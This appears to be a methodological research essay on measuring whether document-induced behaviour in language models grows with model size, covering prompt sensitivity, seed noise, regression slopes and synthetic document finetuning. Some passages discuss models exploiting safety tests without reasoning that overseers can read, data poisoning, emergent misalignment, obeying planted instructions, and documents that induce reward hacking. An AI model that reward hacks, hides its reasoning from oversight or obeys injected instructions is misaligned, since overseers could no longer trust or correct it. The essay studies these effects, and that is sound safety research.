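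A prompt can also favor some models by resembling the finetuning data, as Strong CoT does. It includes a line of thinking where the model can write that it is a German-speaking chatbot before it replies. The model then only has to follow what it wrote, so the test partly measures recall, which even small models learned to do. The 0.4B, 1.3B and 175B models each got their highest score with Strong CoT, but the 6.7B model scored 9 points lower with it than with the default prompt.

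Berglund and colleagues had a different reason to avoid written reasoning. If a model could exploit a safety test only by reasoning in writing, human overseers could read the reasoning and step in. The researchers were worried about models that could exploit the test without writing out their reasoning.

The in-context baseline prompt has labeled fields and instruction-following examples that the default out-of-context prompt lacks. The ratio of the two scores therefore partly reflects this difference in format, which could affect small and large models differently.

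### Are larger models less sensitive to wording?

If larger models are less sensitive to wording, an awkward prompt will reduce the measured behavior more in small models and make a rise with size look steeper than it is. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is mixed on whether sensitivity shrinks with size.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label. On one task, removing the colons after two labels raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Across 53 classification tasks, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten random formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the gap persisted in larger and instruction-tuned models.

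They also measured how often a change of format reverses a comparison. When either LLaMA-2 13B or 70B led by at least 2 points on one format, the other led by at least 2 points on a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions. Asking more questions would not have revealed the problem, because each result reliably measured performance on one format.

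Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026), Liu and Chu found that the template around a question typically influences a model's raw output scores more than the question does.

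The best recent evidence that larger models are less sensitive to prompt wording comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They split a model's log-odds for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words, such as "green" and "hand" together in "He is a green hand". Then they made small changes to the prompt template and measured the relative change in each contribution. Their score runs from 0, where nothing changes, to 2, where every contribution vanishes or flips sign.

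Fifty open models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Within a series, larger models had lower scores, including on paraphrases and open-ended questions. Base models were more sensitive than their instruction-tuned versions, which matters here because the chatbot experiment used base models.

However, the score describes what happens inside a model and doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Qin and colleagues found that most of the strong contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. A larger model could have steadier internal contributions and still lose as much accuracy on a bad prompt as a smaller one.

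Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, directly measured the accuracy of models that take both images and text. They asked multiple-choice questions in 48 formats, with different option labels, punctuation and separators, and rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position would cancel out. The table shows their results for smaller and larger models on one dataset.

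| Family | Smaller model, accuracy range | Larger model, accuracy range | Formats on which the larger model won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B and 32B) | 72.7–81.7% | 78.9–81.5% | 41 of 48 |
| Gemma-3 (4B and 27B) | 32.3–36.3% | 41.8–47.7% | 48 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 (nano and mini) | 57.2–61.4% | 67.6–71.8% | 48 of 48 |

The range of scores across prompt formats narrowed with model size in Qwen, widened in Gemma and stayed the same in GPT-5.2. The format could change which size scored higher only in Qwen, where the average gap between the two models was 3 points and the smaller model's scores varied by 9. In the other two families, the gap was more than 10 points and no format reversed the order.

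Other evidence suggests that sensitivity levels off or follows no steady pattern. *Promptception* (2025), which also tested models that take images, found that a 1B model was highly sensitive, 8B and 38B models were about equally sensitive, and closed models such as GPT-4o were more sensitive than the mid-sized open ones. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) is closer to the chatbot experiment because it measures a behavior instead of right answers. It tested how often nine open models of 3B to 70B sided uncritically with a user as cues such as distress or a request for reassurance were added to the prompt. In an exploratory analysis, sensitivity did not fall steadily with size. But the nine models come from several families, and the added cues arguably give a model some reason to answer differently.

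The trend in the GPT-3 chatbot scores is the opposite of the one Qin and colleagues found. The range across the seven prompts is 14, 17, 28 and 37 points, from the smallest model to the largest. This probably doesn't mean that larger GPT-3 models are less stable, because a model whose best score is 14% can't lose more than 14 points to a bad prompt.

### When the model knows the fact but the test does not bring it up

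Ordinary benchmarks state the task in the prompt. In the chatbot experiment, the prompt also has to cue a description the model saw in training, so changing the wording can remove that cue as well as make the question unclear.

Researchers have seen the same difficulty, often called the salience problem, with synthetic document finetuning, in which a model is finetuned on many realistic, machine-written documents that all assert or imply the same claim. The model states the claim when asked about it directly, but the claim does not affect its behavior in a test situation where it ought to matter.

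*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested whether a model changes its behavior when it comes to believe that certain behavior earns rewards. For each belief, the researchers generated about 4,600 documents describing what authorities reward. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a model couldn't succeed by imitation. In early experiments, the finetuned models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly, but the belief often did not appear in the tasks that followed.

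They responded by removing two parts of the standard recipe, a marker at the start of each document and ordinary pretraining text mixed in with the documents. Earlier researchers had added both to make the claim less salient, because models were mentioning it in answers to unrelated questions. The post *narrow finetuning is different*, which discusses the limits of such experiments, describes this opposite failure and suggests that what a model learns from a narrow set of documents is more fragile when the context changes.

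The failure isn't universal. Anthropic implanted the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F in a 70B Llama model, then asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The model used the false temperature in its reasoning, even though the question was several steps removed from the original claim. In the chatbot experiment, Berglund and colleagues diluted the documents with ordinary web text, and accuracy fell only slightly when that text made up 35% of the mix and modestly when it made up 80%.

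Salience can distort a size trend because experimenters tend to adjust the documents until the behavior appears in the model they are working with. If that model is large, smaller ones may know the claim equally well but need a stronger cue. The behavior would then increase with size, but a more explicit prompt would flatten the trend. Writing documents that closely resemble the test situation would strengthen the cue for models of every size, but it would also make the test easier and less like the original worry, which was that a model would apply what it had read to a different setting.

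### Testing with more than one prompt

Testing extra prompts takes little compute compared with the other remedies. A comparison of four model sizes with three seeds each has 12 finetuned models, and testing them all on ten prompts with 700 questions per prompt takes 84,000 short replies.

Experimenters should write the prompts before testing any model and report results for all of them, including the bad ones. The prompts should vary in how strongly they point to the description, for instance with the chatbot's name in some and an alias in others. If experimenters need a default prompt, they can choose it using behaviors that are not in the final test, as with the learning rate.

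Results for each prompt are more informative than a single average. Averaged over all seven prompts, the four GPT-3 models score 7%, 10%, 14% and 25%, a rise of 18 points. With the best prompt for each size, they score 14%, 18%, 29% and 42%, a rise of 28 points. The averages are lower partly because they include prompts on which every model scored near the floor, and the best-prompt figures are inflated because those prompts were selected for their high scores.

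It is better to calculate the rise separately for each prompt and report how much it varies. The seven rises in the GPT-3 table average 18 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 28 if the prompts are treated as a random sample of those an experimenter might have written. They aren't a random sample, since two of them are versions of two others, but the width of the interval gives a fair idea of how imprecise an estimate of the slope from one prompt is.

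Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over plausible formats, and they built a search method that estimates it without running every format on every question. The range grows as more formats are tried. In their data, going from 10 formats to 20 widened it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Ranges are therefore comparable between model sizes only if each model is tested with the same number of formats.

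Tests with answer options also need several option orders, as in the eight prompt variations that Tice and colleagues averaged over. Rosenthal and colleagues found differences between formats even though they rotated the options, so an experimenter has to average over both formats and orders.

Running the in-context baseline on every prompt would also help. If the smallest GPT-3 model scored zero on the Python prompt even when the prompt stated Pangolin's habit, that prompt could not show whether the model had learned to act on the description.

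## How many model sizes does it take to tell a rising trend from a flat one?

If size had no effect on how well models act on descriptions, and their scores differed only by chance, two models would still score in rising order half the time. Three would do so 1 time in 6 and four 1 time in 24, because $k$ scores can fall in $k!$ orders and only one of them rises with size.

Berglund and colleagues base their claim of a rise with size on four GPT-3 models and two LLaMA-1 models. If size had no effect, the two LLaMA-1 models would still appear in rising order half the time. The GPT-3 order is better evidence, because four models would appear in rising order by chance only 1 time in 24. That is about 4%, just under the conventional 5% threshold, but it assumes a single test. An experimenter who measures five unrelated behaviors on four model sizes has a 19% chance of seeing at least one perfect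 rise even if size does nothing.

The second set of ten tasks is a better check on the rise than the agreement between prompts because it required new finetuning, although it used the same four pretrained models.

### What error bars over seeds leave out

Berglund and colleagues finetuned each model with three seeds. Error bars from such runs indicate how much a score would vary if someone repeated the finetuning with the same documents on the same pretrained model. They don't cover variation from using seven other chatbots, other paraphrases or another model family, or from chance in pretraining. If the 6.7B model happened to be unusually good at antonyms after pretraining, all three finetuned versions would share that advantage.

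The variance of a model's average score therefore has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread between finetuning runs, $m$ is the number of runs, and $\tau$ is how far a pretrained model typically sits above or below the trend for reasons other than its size. More runs reduce only the contribution from $\sigma$. With invented values of $\sigma = 0.25$ nats and $\tau = 0.1$ nats, eight runs give a standard deviation of 0.13 nats and eighty runs give 0.10. Averaging out $\tau$ requires more pretrained models.

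Three seeds are too few to estimate $\sigma$ well. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports finetuning a 35B model three times, changing only the seed. The standard deviation was 4.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. Even so, the spread between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the same study.

An experimenter also can't borrow a noise estimate from another task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the variance of accuracy over five seeds was 18.22 on one standard language test and 0.07 on another, or standard deviations of about 4.3 and 0.3 points. Behavioral scores can be noisy too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of one finetuned Llama 1B model was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

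Meinke and Evans ran the teacher task eight times per model, but their averages for davinci, the 175B GPT-3 model, still seem noisy. The average effect was 0.52 nats over eight runs but 0.69 over the four runs they compared with davinci-002. If those four were among the original eight, the other four must have averaged 0.35. The two halves would then differ by 0.34 nats, more than the 0.21-nat difference between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

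A possible reason is that the eight runs were not independent. For each random selection of six countries, Meinke and Evans made four datasets by reversing the descriptions, the continental pattern, or both. Eight runs would then cover only two selections of countries, and any peculiarity of one selection would affect four runs. They acknowledge a similar problem in the weather task, where they treated data points as independent although each model contributed two.

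### A straight line through four points

Ranking the models ignores how far apart their scores are. A regression uses the scores themselves. It fits the line $y = a + b\,x$, where $y$ is the effect of the descriptions in nats, $x$ is the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count, and the slope $b$ is the change in effect for each tenfold increase in size. The estimated slope and its standard error are

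$$\hat b = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar x)^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of the points from the line.

The effects for the four GPT-3 models, from smallest to largest, were 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52 nats. The least-squares slope is 0.407/3.95 = 0.103 nats per tenfold increase in model size. The scatter $s$ is 0.093, so the standard error of the slope is $0.093/\sqrt{3.95} = 0.047$.

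With plenty of data, a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With four points it extends 4.30 standard errors, because fitting a line leaves only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter. The interval is therefore 0.10 ± 0.20, or −0.10 to 0.30. The data are compatible with anything from a fall as steep as the fitted rise to a rise three times as steep.

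This calculation assumes that the true relation is a straight line on the logarithmic scale and that the scatter is independent, bell-shaped and equally large at every size. Four points are too few to check these assumptions. The calculation also treats the sizes as exact, though they are estimates.

Meinke and Evans ran a second condition that added what could be called confirmed descriptions, which are true statements about countries that appear in the demonstrations. These give the model evidence that descriptions predict profiles. They also ran the variants described earlier, plus one whose descriptions named only a country's largest cities. The table gives all the GPT-3 effects in nats, along with slopes and 95% intervals that were calculated in the same way and do not appear in their paper.

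| Version of the task | 0.4B | 1.3B | 6.7B | 175B | Slope per tenfold increase | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.10 (−0.10 to 0.30) | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Original, confirmed descriptions added | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.02 (−0.14 to 0.17) | 1.61 | 1.12 |
| Capital city in the prompt | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.08 (−0.04 to 0.21) | 0.35 | 0.46 |
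| Capital city, confirmed descriptions added | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.23) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Descriptions name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.11) | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Only cities, confirmed descriptions added | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.11) | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Descriptions avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.27) | 1.06 | 0.37 |
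| Avoid both words, confirmed descriptions added | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.13) | 1.20 | 0.94 |

Every interval includes zero, but every slope is positive and the 175B model beats the 0.4B model in all eight rows. That looks more like a small rise than no trend. However, the rows are far from independent, because the capital-city rows test the same finetuned models as the first two rows, and the conditions with and without confirmed descriptions share controls. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate experiments would be.

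The confirmed descriptions mostly flattened the size trend by helping the small models. In the original task they added 0.30 and 0.38 nats at the two smallest sizes, and 0.14 and 0.12 at the two largest. If a paper reported only one of the two conditions, readers' idea of the size trend would depend on which one.

The repeated runs give a second way to estimate the uncertainty. Meinke and Evans report an interval of ±0.24 nats for the four davinci runs, which implies a standard error of about 0.12 for their mean, or 0.087 for a mean of eight runs. That nearly matches the scatter of 0.093 around the line, so run-to-run noise alone could explain the dip at 1.3B. If every size is equally noisy, the slope's 95% interval narrows to between 0.02 and 0.19, which barely excludes zero. But this treats a noise estimate from four runs as exact, and allowing for its uncertainty widens the interval to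 about −0.04 to 0.24.

The slope also depends on which davinci figure is used. Replacing 0.52 with 0.69 raises the slope from 0.10 to 0.17, and replacing 0.52 with 0.35, the average the other four runs would have had, lowers it to 0.04. The largest model has this much influence because it is so far from the other three on the size axis.

A line fits two points exactly, so the two Llama-2 sizes leave no scatter from which to calculate an interval. Whether the drop of 0.47 from 7B to 13B is meaningful therefore depends on how noisy the runs are. If Llama-2 runs were as noisy as davinci's, the drop would be almost four standard errors. Meinke and Evans ran the medical-advice task on the 7B chat model, and twenty runs gave an interval of ±0.36. At that noise level, the drop would be only 1.2 standard errors.

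The chatbot results also look less secure after a regression. On the default prompt, the GPT-3 averages of 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% give a slope of 10.6 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size, with an interval from 1.4 to 19.8. In log-odds, the slope is 0.64 nats with an interval from −0.04 to 1.32, so the rise is statistically significant in percentage points but narrowly misses significance in log-odds. The log-odds interval also overlaps the teacher task's, so the contrast between the two 2023 results is not firmly established either.

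### No trend found, or shown to be flat?

An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the slope is zero, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a trend. If the true slope on the teacher task were 0.10 and the scatter 0.09 nats, an experiment with the four GPT-3 sizes would find a significant trend only about one time in four. Meinke and Evans's phrase "no clear scaling trends" is fair, but readers could easily mistake it for a finding that the trend is flat.

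To claim flatness, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, explains the procedure for a regression slope. The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the smallest slope that would matter. The starting assumption is then the reverse of the usual one, namely that the true slope is at least as large as the margin in one direction or the other:

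$$H_0: b \le -\Delta \ \text{ or } \ b \ge \Delta$$

We reject that assumption at the usual 5% level when the 90% interval for the slope lies entirely between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.

As an illustration, a trend could count as flat if its 90% interval lies within ±0.2 nats per tenfold increase in model size. For the original teacher task, the interval runs from −0.03 to 0.24, which extends beyond that margin, so the test is inconclusive. With confirmed descriptions added, the interval for the same four models runs from −0.09 to 0.12, so the trend counts as flat.

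The weak point is the choice of margin, which Campbell calls hard to justify and which must not depend on the data. Choosing 0.2 after seeing an interval that ends at 0.12 proves very little. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin the data support. It had the opposite difficulty, because with more than eleven thousand paired trials even a negligible effect would have been statistically significant.

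For the teacher task, the tightest margins are 0.24 nats without confirmed descriptions and 0.12 with them. A slope of 0.24 would add about 0.63 nats between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models. If the smallest model's effect stayed at 0.31 nats, a country's chance of a female teacher would rise from 20% to 39% in the largest model, compared with the 30% that Meinke and Evans's data imply.

A forecast needs even more precision, because an error in the slope shifts the prediction more the farther the line extends beyond the data. Extending the fitted line to a model ten times larger than davinci predicts an effect of 0.61 nats, with a 95% interval for the line from 0.05 to 1.16. Effects at those limits would raise a 20% baseline to 21% or 44%. The interval assumes the line stays straight.

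### Trends that turned when larger models arrived

The best-known warning against that assumption comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Entrants submitted a dataset with plots of its size trend on GPT-3 models. The organizers then tested the entries on Anthropic and DeepMind models that entrants could not access. Eleven of 99 submissions won prizes, and for most of them the downward trend held in the majority of model families. That is much stronger support than either 2023 finetuning experiment had.

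Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, later ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models at 1B, 8B, 62B and 540B parameters. The largest was about twice the size of any model in the contest. Accuracy still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, forming a U shape, and on one it rose throughout.

They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model learns the distractor and so answers wrongly with confidence, while a large one can ignore the distractor and do what was asked. In one prize task, models had to judge from a bet's odds whether it had been wise. In all the worked examples in the prompt, good bets had won and bad bets had lost, so a model could judge them by the outcome alone. In the final question, the outcome and the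 odds disagreed. Accuracy on this task fell across three GPT-3 sizes and GPT-3.5, then jumped to 100% for GPT-4.

The U-shapes deserve some of the same suspicion as the trends they overturned, because they rest on four sizes of one model family, and Wei and colleagues' 1B model had trained on only 40 billion tokens. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, the larger PaLM models still scored below the small ones. The shape of the trend also depended on the prompt, since adding one worked example turned all four remaining downward trends U-shaped or flat.

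Performance can also improve with scale and then decline, as McKenzie and colleagues found on a task that tested whether models would ignore an instruction planted in their input. Small models couldn't do the basic task of copying or capitalizing a sentence. Somewhat larger models correctly copied the planted instruction, and the largest began to obey it instead.

The teacher task resembles the distractor tasks in that the demonstrations offer an easily learned pattern and the descriptions call for an exception to it. If medium-sized models absorb the pattern better than small ones, and only much larger models apply the exception, a nearly level line up to 175B might be the bottom of a U-shaped curve. Meinke and Evans's data can neither support nor exclude this.

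A newer example is emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The training data are demonstrations, so this isn't document-induced behavior, but the size question is the same. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites an earlier study by Dickson and colleagues that covered models from 1B to 32B and found larger models somewhat less affected. That result was not significant, and the study had only a 49% chance of detecting an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 13 models from 4B to 671B and found that misalignment tended to increase with size (correlation 0.67, $p = 0.012$).

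The correlation depends heavily on the largest models. Among the twelve open models, only those of 235B and 671B showed the effect on both seeds tested. An experimenter who could test only models up to 120B would have had little reason to expect the effect in larger ones. Three models showed a significant effect on only one seed, including the 70B Llama, whose misalignment gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 points on one seed and 2.06 on the other. The models also came from four families, and the 13 models covered fewer than 13 sizes because two were the base and post-trained versions of the same 671B model.

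Changing the test data can reverse a trend even when the models stay the same. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) tests how well language models with 14M to 1.4B parameters predict the time people spend reading each word of Chinese text. On one set of reading times, the largest model predicted best on every measure. On a second, a 160M model beat both larger models late in training. On a third, the 1.4B model ended up worse than the 14M model.

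Comparing models within a single family does not guarantee a consistent trend either. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025), a study of whether models can tell impossible events from improbable ones, reports that the three smallest BLOOM models outperformed the larger 3B and 7B models. The smallest XGLM model also outperformed the rest of its family.

### More sizes, in more families

One remedy is to test several sizes in each of several families and allow every family its own starting level. The regression becomes

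$$y_{f,i} = a_f + b \log_{10} N_{f,i} + \text{noise}$$

where $a_f$ is the level of family $f$, and $N_{f,i}$ is the parameter count of its $i$-th model. Statisticians call the $a_f$ terms fixed effects. They absorb anything that raises or lowers a whole family equally, such as its pretraining data, so the slope reflects only comparisons between models in the same family. A family with one size contributes nothing to it.

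In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used this design to test whether larger models pick up harmful behavior more readily when a small fraction of their finetuning data is harmful. They finetuned 24 open models from eight families, from 1.5B to 72B parameters, and regressed the change in each model's behavior on the logarithm of its size. The regression included fixed effects for the family and the harmful fraction, and its standard errors allowed for correlation between related results. The slope after five epochs was positive on all three datasets and significant on two, with $p$-values of 0.001, 0.022 and 0.129. One family, Gemma-2, appeared to have a negative slope. They noticed this only after seeing the results, and the most extreme of eight families will look extreme partly by luck, so they shrank its estimated slope toward those of the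 other families. The probability that Gemma-2's slope was negative was still above 95% on two datasets. However, they used one learning rate for all 24 models, and fixed effects can't correct for a learning rate that suits some sizes better than others.

On the original teacher task, the regression with family effects combines the four GPT-3 models with the two Llama-2 models and gives a slope of 0.09 nats per tenfold increase in model size, about half the 0.17 from pooling all six models and ignoring family. But the 95% interval runs from −0.26 to 0.43, wider than for GPT-3 alone. The Llama-2 pair trends steeply downward while the GPT-3 models trend upward, and the regression treats this disagreement as noise. Adding a family helps average out differences between families only when there are enough families.

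The number of model sizes needed within one family depends on the noise. This table assumes a scatter of 0.09 nats around the line, as in the teacher task, and sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.4B to 175B. The last column gives the chance, to the nearest 5%, of a significant result if the true slope is 0.10.

| Number of sizes | Typical 95% interval for the slope | Chance of detecting a slope of 0.10 |
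|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±0.61 | 15% |
| 4 | ±0.20 | 25% |
| 5 | ±0.14 | 35% |
| 6 | ±0.11 | 45% |
| 8 | ±0.09 | 60% |
| 12 | ±0.07 | 80% |

Going from three sizes to five helps most, mainly because the experimenter can then roughly estimate how noisy the results are. After that, the gains come slowly. Pythia's eight sizes would give an interval of about ±0.11 and roughly an even chance of detecting the slope, because they cover a narrower range than GPT-3's four. A steeper trend would need far fewer sizes. At a slope of 0.64 nats, the chatbot experiment's estimate, four sizes would almost always be enough if the scatter were as small as in the teacher task. However, the scatter in the chatbot experiment was about three times larger.

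Extra sizes help only if every model faces the same test. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether small models repeat a software command that has just failed. He made the failing commands by applying fixed errors to correct ones and gave identical items to all six models. If he had collected each model's own mistakes instead, each size would have had a different set of questions, because larger models make rarer and harder mistakes. For the teacher task, this means using the same selections of countries at every size. Any oddity in a selection would then tend to shift all the models together and have little effect on the slope.

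## Do experiments with long synthetic documents show a trend with size?

Many scores in the 2023 chatbot experiment were close to zero, partly because short descriptions taught the models little. Synthetic document finetuning uses many long documents about one claim and has much stronger effects, so it should make a size trend easier to see, but few researchers have used it for that purpose. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared open models from 1B to 72B parameters, and *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues) compared four internal Anthropic models. Both found that some measures rose with size and others did not clearly rise.

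### From a claim to a finetuned model

The usual recipe comes from Anthropic. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves in accordance with it, and "belief" has that limited sense here. They reported that their method could implant all but the most implausible claims. Slocum and colleagues refined it into these steps:

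1. Write a "universe context", which is a description, several paragraphs long, of a world where the claim is true. For the false claim that Kansas voters removed abortion rights from their constitution in 2022, it includes a 52–48 margin, an account of the turnout and a six-week ban that followed.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
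3. Put a marker at the start of each document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, to make the claim less salient.
4. Finetune a chat model on the mixture with LoRA, training it to predict the text as in pretraining.
5. Test the model on questions about the claim and on tasks where the claim matters indirectly. A model trained on a false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, for example.

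The second step can produce many documents. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used 75 document types for each key fact, 40 ideas for each type and one to ten documents for each idea, which makes 3,000 to 30,000 documents per fact.

Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens about a single claim. At their usual batch size of 8, the synthetic documents alone account for 5,000 updates. The GPT-3 models in the chatbot experiment received about 394 updates in total for all ten chatbots.

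This much training reduces two of the confounds in the chatbot experiment. Small models' slower learning matters less when every model gets thousands of exposures, and fewer scores are at the floor, though more are at the ceiling. The results are also weak evidence of what a model would learn from a few published papers, and such heavy training can damage general skills. Hu and colleagues found that their finetuned models wrote correct Python functions less often.

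Most of these experiments also start from a post-trained chat model. The model therefore sees the documents after post-training, whereas a real model would see them before, and the documents aren't formatted as conversations. Researchers who use the method have seen chat models continue into random text instead of ending a reply. This happened in almost no replies for one open model and in 2% to 10% for another with 120B parameters. If the damage varies with size, it will affect the measured size trend.

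Two 2026 projects train on the documents at an earlier stage, which would suit a size comparison better than finetuning chat models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trains the pretrained model on the documents, then transfers the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained version. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train on documents about a model's intended principles, after pretraining and before alignment finetuning. They report that two models with identical alignment finetuning can adopt different values depending on those documents.

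### False facts in models from 1B to 72B

Slocum and colleagues compared model sizes in an appendix, implanting six false claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families. Two claims were obviously false (for example, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance), two were subtle technical falsehoods (for example, that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane) and two were false accounts of recent events.

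Three tests measured belief. In one, the model answered open-ended questions, and another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The second was a multiple-choice question with a true and a false option. In the hardest, the model read full descriptions of both the true and the false world and chose which was more likely to be real.

As model size increased, belief in the implanted facts stayed roughly flat on the open-ended questions and rose on the other two tests. Slocum and colleagues concluded that larger models believe implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, and suggested that larger models generalize better from small amounts of finetuning data.

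The flat result is a ceiling effect. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that scores were already near saturation, so the result can't show that size makes no difference. The two rises are more informative, particularly because they come from several families and the researchers compared each model with smaller ones in its own family. Pooling the families would have been risky, since Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with reasoning off, scored about 20% lower on both harder tests than models of similar size.

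The method could have exaggerated the rises. Slocum and colleagues developed it through repeated trials on the 70B Llama model, which then showed the strongest belief of all the open models. They say they can't tell whether that model is easier to influence or whether they had adapted the method to it. Choosing documents and settings on the largest Llama would steepen the Llama trend, just as choosing a prompt on the largest model would. They also say the method works across families without model-specific optimization, so the smaller models apparently did not get their own settings.

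Differences in what the models knew beforehand could bias the trend the other way. On the two-option test, a small model that knows nothing about Roman concrete will pick the false option about half the time before finetuning, while a large model that knows the right answer will pick it much less often. Across 24 false claims, the probability that a model gave to the false option before finetuning predicted how well the method worked, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. If larger models start lower and finish higher, the documents change them by more than the final scores suggest. Reporting the change in log-odds from each model's baseline would account for this.

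None of the three tests required the model to do anything with the claim, so they are closer to recall than to action. Slocum and colleagues ran their indirect tasks mainly on the 70B Llama model. Even long documents can change a model's beliefs without changing its behavior. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of a model's answers to direct questions but not its behavior on downstream tasks. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which replicates some of Wang and colleagues' results, calls the metrics the core problem, because a language model has a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief to check. Showing that belief rises with size therefore doesn't establish that document-induced behavior does too.

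Slocum and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and again found the strongest belief in the largest model, though OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes. Because OpenAI's service could not train the models on plain documents, they used invented conversations in which an assistant asserts the false claim. These conversations demonstrate the tested behavior, so the result can't be added to the trend for documents.

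### Measuring size at more than one dose

Training every model size on several amounts of text would reduce the ceiling problem. Slocum and colleagues varied the amount of text, using 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents, but did not compare model sizes. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more.

An invented example shows what a single dose can hide. Suppose belief follows the curve

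$$B(D) = \frac{D}{D + D_{50}}$$

where $D$ is the number of documents and $D_{50}$ is the number a model needs to reach 50%. Let $D_{50}$ be 8,000 for a small model and 2,000 for a large one, so that the large model learns four times as efficiently.

| Documents | Small model | Large model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6% | 20% | 14 |
| 2,000 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 56% | 83% | 28 |
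| 40,000 | 83% | 95% | 12 |

An experiment run only at 40,000 documents would show a modest rise with size, and one run only at 2,000 would show a steep rise. In log-odds the gap is 1.39 nats in every row, but noise makes it hard to measure when scores are close to 0% or 100%. Real curves may not have this shape, but estimating $D_{50}$ for each size would still avoid the ceiling, as it would for recall. The estimate would also relate more directly to what a model might pick up from scattered documents in pretraining.

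This dose experiment would require four training runs instead of one for each model size and claim. Generating the documents is a smaller obstacle, since the experimenter can reuse one set for all sizes. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 per claim to generate 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues came closer to the original question because their documents describe how an AI system behaves. One set described a world in which Claude, Anthropic's chat model, always reward hacks when it can, meaning that it gets a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. Another set described a world in which Claude never does this. Neither set contained examples of reward hacking.

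The experiments used pretrained models, which avoids the problem of starting from chat models. Four of the models came from an internal series labeled S, M, L and XL, and the fifth was a separate pretrained Haiku model. Each was finetuned for three epochs on 149.9 million tokens of documents that described reward hacking or 92.3 million tokens of documents that described its absence.

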